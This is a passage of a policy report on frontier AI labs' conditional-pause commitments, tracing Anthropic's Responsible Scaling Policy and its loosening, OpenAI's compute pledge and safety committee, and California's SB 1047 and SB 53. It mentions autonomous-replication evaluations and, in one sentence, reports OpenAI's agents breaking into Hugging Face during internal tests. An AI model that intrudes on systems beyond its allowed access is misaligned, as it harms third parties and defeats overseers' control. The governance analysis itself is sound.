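Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause, and how similar another lab's model must be before that lab has to stop too. A narrow definition of "similar" would let rivals carry on, while under a broad one a single bad result could stop most of the industry, giving labs a strong incentive to avoid finding such results. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

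They do cite evidence that experts liked the basic idea. In a survey with 51 respondents from AGI labs, universities and civil society, 98% agreed that labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

The survey is good evidence that people in this small field, including some at the labs, did not regard a conditional pause as a fringe idea. It can't show what AI researchers in general thought, because the respondents were invited experts rather than a random sample. Even in a random sample of about 50 people, a result of 93% would be compatible with true support of roughly 82% to 97%. Some of the 51 respondents presumably skipped the question, since no whole number out of 51 rounds to 93%. The wording also made agreement easy, because people could agree whether they expected the next model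 to be "sufficiently dangerous" or expected no such model for twenty years.

The same respondents were less keen on labs checking one another's work, averaging 0.7 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Lab staff averaged 1.2, academics 0.3 and people in civil society 0.2, but these differences were not statistically significant.

### Anthropic writes a pause into its own rules

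Anthropic had already adopted a conditional pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to make them safe (Anthropic, 2023). ARC Evals had developed the general approach and advised on the policy.

The policy concerns catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the safety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of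 being able to copy itself and operate alone.

ASL-3 required two sets of safeguards. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and even a state would find stealing them expensive. Before using or releasing the model, it had to let world-class experts try to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe, and the experts had to fail. The rules also covered use inside the company, which staff had to monitor for signs of harm, keeping records for at least 30 days.

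Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from other sources. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic also aimed to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

Suppose a model can first trigger the tests at 10 units of effective compute. The real danger then begins at 60. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches 10 and finds nothing, so the next test comes at nearly 40. That is still below 60, which leaves some room for training to continue while staff run the test.

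At 40 units, the testers give the model five tasks that would each take a human specialist between two and eight hours. One of Anthropic's sample tasks was to write a simple program that spreads across undefended computers. The model gets ten tries at each task, at up to about $1,000 a try, and passes the task if it succeeds once. A model that succeeds twice at one task, once at each of two others and never at the remaining two would pass three of the five tasks. That is 60%, which is above the 50% threshold, even though only 4 of its 50 tries succeeded.

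Anthropic then has to check its safeguards. If the ASL-3 security measures are ready, it turns them on and carries on training. If they are not, it must pause training and investigate. What happens next depends on what it finds:

- If the test was too cautious and the model is nowhere near ASL-3, Anthropic writes a better test, updates the policy and resumes.
- If the model is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security measures are in place.
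- If the model is already past ASL-3, Anthropic locks down the weights, and senior managers decide whether to delete them.

A single missed warning could use up this seemingly generous margin. A model that succeeds in one try out of ten at every task has roughly the ability that the pass mark was meant to catch. If each try is independent, the model has a 65% chance of passing any one task and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, so nearly a quarter of the time it would not trigger a pause. The next fourfold increase would take it from 40 units to 160, far beyond the danger point at 60, unless one of the three-monthly tests caught it first. Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders and expected to improve them.

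The policy also required Anthropic to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that other companies' models were just as dangerous. An emergency exception allowed it to loosen the rules substantially if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a catastrophe with AI, but it would have to consult governments first.

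### Other labs and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI said it would release only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and would further develop only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, under which it planned to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model came close to a dangerous level before protections were ready, Google DeepMind could pause work or add other precautions.

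That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. In a later statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic welcomed such commitments from "over 16" companies and called its own policy the first of its kind.

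In about eight months, the conditional pause went from a forum proposal to something most leading labs said they accepted. But the labs could revoke their rules, and the rules left out the central idea of coordinated pausing, that a lab must stop when a rival's model fails a test. Because each lab's promise covered only its own models, competitive pressure stayed largely the same.

### Who decides when to stop

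Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended policies like the RSP as pauses done right. They specify what would start a pause and what would end it, and the open letter specified neither. When Anthropic announced the RSP, it argued that such a rule gives a lab a commercial reason to solve safety problems, since solving them lets it build the next model. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt similar commitments. Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* went further and described the RSP as a possible prototype for regulation.

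The commercial incentive rewards a lab for anything that lets training resume, whether that is proving that a model is safe or deciding that the test was too strict. Anthropic's procedure allowed for the second, which can be legitimate because early tests are likely to be crude. But Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the test, judged the result and could rewrite the rule. Changes needed board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, one commenter doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice. In another online discussion, a commenter pointed out that Anthropic had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon, which gave it a strong reason to decide that a model was not yet at ASL-3.

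One remedy is to tie the thresholds to something the lab cannot easily redefine. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested stating them as yearly probabilities of harm before any safeguards. If a lab put ASL-4 at one in 10,000, for example, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million. This would make different labs' thresholds comparable, but they would still be hard to measure, since nobody has a reliable way to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk in a new kind of system.

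Another essay, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, argued that no lab had shown a responsible policy for deciding which models to train. At best, it said, Anthropic was close to a responsible policy for deploying models, assuming they were safe to create and test. The criticism is partly unfair, because Anthropic's RSP did promise to stop training. But the measures that would let training continue at ASL-3 were mainly protections against theft. Anthropic left the harder question of how to show that a model would not itself try to cause harm for ASL-4, which it had not yet defined.

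Other critics suspected that labs had accepted conditional pauses because promising to stop later didn't require them to change anything now. They expected that when a test did trigger a pause, the lab would look for the smallest fix that would let it resume, and argue that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. Nobody could test this prediction in 2023, though several labs, including Anthropic, later weakened their promises.

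Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe wrote that many in the AI safety community privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly praised responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because they seemed more achievable. They argued that politicians then concluded experts thought there was an acceptable way to continue, and treated anyone who wanted a halt as an extremist. Leahy and Gabe called such praise lying, even if each statement was true.

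A reader replied that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a $20-an-hour minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20. Another reader wondered how many people at the labs and their funders really believed that progress should stop, since some of those supposedly hiding that belief might simply disagree with it.

The minimum-wage reply is right about the principle, but it doesn't settle whether people were hiding their first choice. A third reader gave some evidence that lab leaders at least understated their fears. Amodei had suggested on a podcast that the chance of catastrophe was between 10% and 25%, but did not give that estimate when he testified to the US Senate. Altman, who had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, told senators only that he feared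 causing "significant harm to the world". These omissions make it harder for a legislator to judge whether a lab that offers to pause later is proposing enough, though they don't show that a conditional pause is a bad policy.

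## 2023 to 2025: A promised share of compute for safety, and the first outside powers to stop a model

A lab that adopts a conditional pause gives up nothing until a test shows danger. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic adopted its rule, OpenAI promised a fixed amount of its computing power for safety research, which should have meant giving something up from the start. Between 2023 and 2025, some people outside the labs' management also held or gained power over what the labs could build or release, and California's legislature tried to create such a power by law.

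### One fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023

OpenAI promised a share of its compute to safety in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The post announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human and then scale up its work with huge amounts of compute, so the plan required chips far more than staff.

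OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the pledge excluded any compute OpenAI secured after July 2023, and it had no schedule. It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI tied the 20% to the new team's effort at the top of the announcement, but further down dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute.

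The fixed base matters a great deal if a company is growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total tripled every year. Tripling is a reasonable guess because Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling annually. A company's total compute could still grow faster or slower.

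OpenAI might have meant to set aside 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, at 5 a year. The table shows each amount as a share of OpenAI's compute.

| | OpenAI's total compute | Share if safety keeps 20 units throughout | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| **Year 2** | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| **Year 3** | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
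| **Year 4** | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Over all four years, safety would get 2% of OpenAI's compute on the generous reading and 0.5% on the other. If OpenAI's compute doubled each year instead of tripling, the shares would be about 5.3% and 1.3%. To give safety 20% of its compute in the fourth year of tripling, OpenAI would have to set aside 540 units, 27 times the amount it promised.

Delay also makes the promise easier to keep. Fifteen units are 15% of the company's compute in year 1 but less than 0.6% in year 4, so a company could put off delivering most of what it promised and then do so with a small share of its compute. The researchers would go without that compute in the years when they were supposed to be solving the problem.

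### What the team got

The team seems to have received much less than 20% even of the original stock. In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said that its compute budget never came close to the promised level. OpenAI set budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The team asked repeatedly, but managers usually refused.

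One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year followed by a large final instalment. The team published research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

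Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's other sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, but Leike was in a position to know, and his account is consistent with theirs.

OpenAI could have argued that it had four years to deliver, so a shortfall after ten months did not strictly break the promise. It could also reasonably have questioned whether 25 people could make good use of a fifth of its computers. It gave neither reason at the time. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical work about future ones.

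That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what share it was devoting to safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would still allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. OpenAI maintained that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company. Altman repeated this in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

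"Safety" covers much more than aligning superintelligence. In 2023, OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse. Under the 2024 wording, it could count that existing work towards the 20%. Neither Kwon nor Altman published figures, so outsiders could not tell how much compute had gone to safety under either definition.

OpenAI later broke up two more safety teams, its AGI readiness team and, in 2026, the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Moving safety staff into ordinary research groups may help them influence how the company builds models. But it also makes a promised share of compute for safety harder to check, because there is no separate team whose compute use an auditor could measure.

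### A third of the research budget

In a paper first circulated in October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called for a larger and more durable commitment. They wanted major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Their co-authors included Stuart Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the paper on 20 May 2024, a day before Kahn's article appeared.

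Only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that developers could not simply train bigger models to solve problems such as dishonest answers, unpredictable behaviour in new situations and the difficulty of understanding a model's internal workings. These problems needed dedicated research, and some might need breakthroughs.

Setting safety spending as a share of the annual budget avoids the flaw in OpenAI's promise. If a lab's research budget grows from $3 billion to $9 billion, the minimum for safety grows from $1 billion to $3 billion. But labs would still have to agree on what counts as safety research. Bengio and colleagues included work on bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse, so a lab could meet the target without spending much on controlling superhuman AI. Some safety research, such as training on human feedback,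 also makes models more capable.

It is also unclear whether a lab could spend so much money well. A lab with a $3 billion budget that now spends 3% on safety would have to go from $90 million to $1 billion to reach one-third, and would be tempted to relabel existing projects. If it were strict about what counted and could find only $200 million of worthwhile safety research, it could spend at most $400 million on everything else. It would then have to cut its capabilities work or find more safety researchers. Bengio and colleagues did not present their proposal as a way to slow AI development, but a strictly enforced minimum share would have that effect.

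No frontier lab publicly accepted the one-third target or explained why it would not. By this report's grades, the labs ignored it. Two of the paper's co-authors were Jeff Clune, who advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who joined it after the paper was written. That shows some sympathy for the idea among people close to a lab, but it doesn't commit Google to anything. Proposals from late 2026 for fixed shares of compute focus more on how outsiders would verify them.

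### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

A lab can spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a dangerous model, so Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to be ready to halt development. In 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI already had the legal power to halt development there. It could order management to stop any project and replace anyone who refused, including the chief executive.

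On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in 2026 that Sutskever testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for the directors. Former directors also testified that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Courthouse News.

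Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, and many were ready to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned after five days. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he and most of the directors who had voted for it left the board.

The board used its power against a chief executive, and no one has shown that it did so to stop a particular model. The directors couldn't exercise their legal right without the cooperation of staff and investors, many of whom stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart. Employees might have accepted a two-month delay to one release much more easily than the loss of Altman. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a narrower veto could work, but it shows that whoever holds a veto needs to keep the support of the people who build the models.

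Most of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's trouble getting compute got worse after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Altman, and that nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the beginning.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI created a narrower power in May 2024, when its board formed a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member, which led to complaints that the company was policing itself. After a 90-day review he left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other three members were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The Decoder reported that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI dealt with their concerns.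 OpenAI (2025) told the organisers of the Paris AI summit that the committee had this authority.

OpenAI could have taken the power away at that point, but the restructuring of October 2025 made this harder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had supervisory powers over OpenAI's nonprofit, and the conditions they set for not opposing the restructuring covered the committee.

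The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This goes further than a conditional pause because the committee can stop a model that passed every test only because nobody thought to test for the right danger.

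Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee remains part of the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings but can't be a member of the board. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes over it go to a court in San Francisco.

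This arrangement only partly meets the report's test for being binding from outside. An attorney general can go to court to preserve the committee's power, but neither official gained the right to judge a model or to order the committee to stop one. OpenAI can also change the committee's authority if it gives California advance notice, and the memorandum does not require California's agreement.

The committee's independence is also limited. Its three other members also sat on the company's board, The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reported in November 2025. The two states required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet done so. It also found no public sign that the committee, whose part-time members oversee a company that makes safety decisions every day,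 had any staff of its own.

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) credited the attorneys general with substantially improving OpenAI's original plan. Kolter said the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had.

Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever used them. In May 2026, he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said OpenAI's management had not resisted. His testimony is the clearest evidence that anybody outside a frontier lab's management had held back a model in these years. But he did not publicly identify the models, the length of the delays or the problems behind them, so it is impossible to tell whether the committee prevented serious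 harm or briefly delayed a release for administrative reasons.

It is also unclear how far the committee can control internal use of models. The two states explicitly mention halting a release. California's right of approval covers safety and security more broadly and might extend to training and testing, but OpenAI has not published the contract defining it. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests in July 2026. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

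### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outsiders power over its board rather than its models. In September 2023 it publicly described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. The trust is meant to make the board weigh humanity's long-term interests alongside those of investors.

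The trustees can't veto a model. If they thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they would have to persuade the board, or appoint directors who agreed with them and wait for those directors to act. That could take months, while a release decision might take days.

Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Having a way to correct a badly designed trust makes sense, but investors could use the same rule to remove a trust that was costing them money. The size of the required majority therefore matters, and Anthropic did not state it in its 2023 description.

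The trustees appointed Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. No public record from this period shows the trust, or the directors it chose, stopping or delaying a model. Anthropic might have been more cautious because the trust existed, but outsiders would have no way to know.

### California's SB 1047

The powers at OpenAI and Anthropic came from choices the companies made about their own structure. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed duties on every developer of very large models that did business in the state. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of such models.

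Before training a model of this kind, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down quickly. The shutdown duty covered training and copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had already downloaded.

The bill would have required the developer, before using or releasing the model, to assess whether it could cause or seriously help to cause a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon attack that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it, even internally, for anything except training and evaluating it.

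Under SB 1047, the developer would still have judged a model's risk first, without needing a licence or advance approval from the state. But independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and California's attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to stop something dangerous. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations.

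The labs set out their positions in letters.

Anthropic initially said it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, but to have much less power to enforce particular safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions. In August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. By then, Anthropic had helped to weaken the state's power to act early. A year before, it had argued that labs should stop before a model became dangerous, but it trusted itself more than California to apply that principle.

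OpenAI opposed the bill. Kwon wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier models. Wiener replied that companies could not escape the law by leaving, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. He agreed that a federal law would be better but pointed out that Congress had not passed one. In May 2023, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that could license powerful models and revoke the licences, which would have given the federal government a veto over them. The California bill was weaker, but it might have become law, while no federal bill was close to passing.

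Google and Meta also wrote letters raising objections. Meta was particularly worried that developers who publish their models' weights might be liable for what strangers did with them. This risk was a serious problem for Meta's strategy at the time. Publishing weights also conflicted with the purpose of the bill, since a developer cannot take them back.

Many people inside the labs disagreed with their employers, and in September more than 100 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta publicly urged Newsom to sign the bill.

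Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models even though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He has a point about specialised models, such as one that designs proteins, but a general model is more likely to acquire several dangerous abilities at once, and the bill would not have prevented a separate law on smaller models.

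### SB 53 and the promises a lab has to keep

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. The law relies mainly on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature passed it.

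| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Developer must write one and follow it | Developer must publish one and follow it |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Developer must have it | No such duty |
| **Model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe** | Developer may not release it, or use it beyond training and evaluation | No ban |
| **Outside audit** | Every year | None |
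| **Power to stop a model** | A court, if the attorney general asks | None |
| **Highest penalty** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or $100 million for a model that used $1 billion worth. Penalties on that scale would have applied only where there was serious harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, however expensive the model is. A lab that expects to earn billions from a new model could treat that as a minor cost, although it might still worry about its reputation.

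SB 53 gives no official a veto, but a company that breaks its own published framework may now have to pay a penalty. If a lab promised in that framework to stop training at some threshold, the state could penalize it for continuing.

That gives a lab a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. The new framework mostly covered models that OpenAI released, whereas the older one also covered models it used internally. OpenAI also left out its commitment to stop developing a model further once it reached the critical level of danger. That commitment stayed in the older document, where it was harder for California to enforce.

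## 2025 to February 2026: Labs loosen their promises to pause

Labs began to loosen their promises well before California could enforce any of them. Anthropic and then OpenAI made their safeguards depend partly on what rivals did, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

### What OpenAI would do about a careless rival

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, still contained a conditional pause. If a model reached the Critical level, for example by being able to fully automate AI research, OpenAI would halt its further development until the company had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI could release a model at the lower level, High, once its safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

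OpenAI also added a clause about its competitors. If another company develops or releases a model at the high or critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
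- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. If terrorists can already get help with a chemical weapon from one company's chatbot, a strict filter on another's does less good.

The clause drew criticism when it came out (Fortune, 2025). The third condition is weak by itself. If a rival's filter stopped 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 99%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be the more protective of the two. The first condition would have to prevent this. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision on that condition, though the board can reverse it. The third condition stops two labs with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each has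 to stay stricter than the other. But both could still lower their safeguards towards the level of a careless lab that has no such clause.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI having to meet the three conditions.

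### Anthropic's gradual retreat

Anthropic had written a similar exception six months before OpenAI did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic allowed itself in 2023 to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 it added a broader exception in a footnote, which let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic’s capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

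Anthropic made other changes at about the same time. In October 2024 it began allowing six months between rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin between the level that triggered its tests and the level it considered dangerous. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk.

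The promise to pause remained in place through all of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The policy described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

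### What version 3.0 removed

That commitment is missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic will carry out some of its old commitments whatever its competitors do, and the firmest of these is to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It now offers the others as recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

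Anthropic's recommendations now include security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, and a safety case for models that can do AI research. The company had previously promised to write a safety case once a model could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. It now recommends one later, once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

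Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. For now, it identifies them with the same two-years-in-one test.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead** | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
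| **Competitors are careful** | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard** | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

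These promises do not cover the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. They also do not cover a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not speed up research enough to count as highly capable. Anthropic could still choose to delay in these cases. Even when it is ahead, its promise lasts only as long as its lead, so if the next lab were two months behind, Anthropic would have about two months for caution.

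### Published goals and reports

Anthropic now has to publish two kinds of document in place of the old promise. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Examples in Anthropic's announcement include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to reach it.

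Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months describing the dangers of its models, the protections in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, including those Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Rules that apply only at release don't cover such models while they remain internal.

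If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, which the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally approve themselves.

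Anthropic must have an outside expert review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed too much from the public version for readers to judge its conclusions properly. The reviewer would see almost everything and could publicly disagree, but could not stop the model. Anthropic said it was already trying out such reviews before they were required.

### The case against pausing alone

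Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one lab pauses while others continue, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The lab that paused gradually loses the advanced models it needs for safety research, along with some of its influence over other labs and governments. A pause by one lab could therefore increase the total risk.

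Suppose a careful lab's models create a 2% chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's create 6%. Without the careful lab's published research and its pressure for regulation, the rival's figure would be 9%. If the careful lab pauses, it removes its own 2 points of risk but adds 3 to the rival's, so the total rises from roughly 8% to 9%. A lone pause reduces total risk only if the lab's models add more risk than its research and pressure for regulation prevent.

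Such a pause might also have been very long. Anthropic's old policy implied that once its models reached higher capability levels, the company would have to protect them against the most capable states. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest form of such security "currently not possible" and said it would probably need help from national security agencies. The employee who led the rewrite thought meeting the old requirements on the expected timetable could have meant stopping for years.

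A pause by Anthropic alone might not have persuaded anyone else either. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, yet it could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. If Anthropic had paused on such evidence, outsiders might have concluded that it was alarmist, and rivals might have found it easier to raise money and recruit.

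The old rule also put pressure on staff to conclude that models were still below the threshold, as a critic had warned in 2023. The employee who led the rewrite said he had felt this pressure but did not think it had led Anthropic to make an unreasonable decision.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

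This is a good argument against an automatic pause of unlimited length. But it depends on an estimate of how much Anthropic's presence protects everyone else, and Anthropic has not published one. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

### A promise that lapses when it costs something

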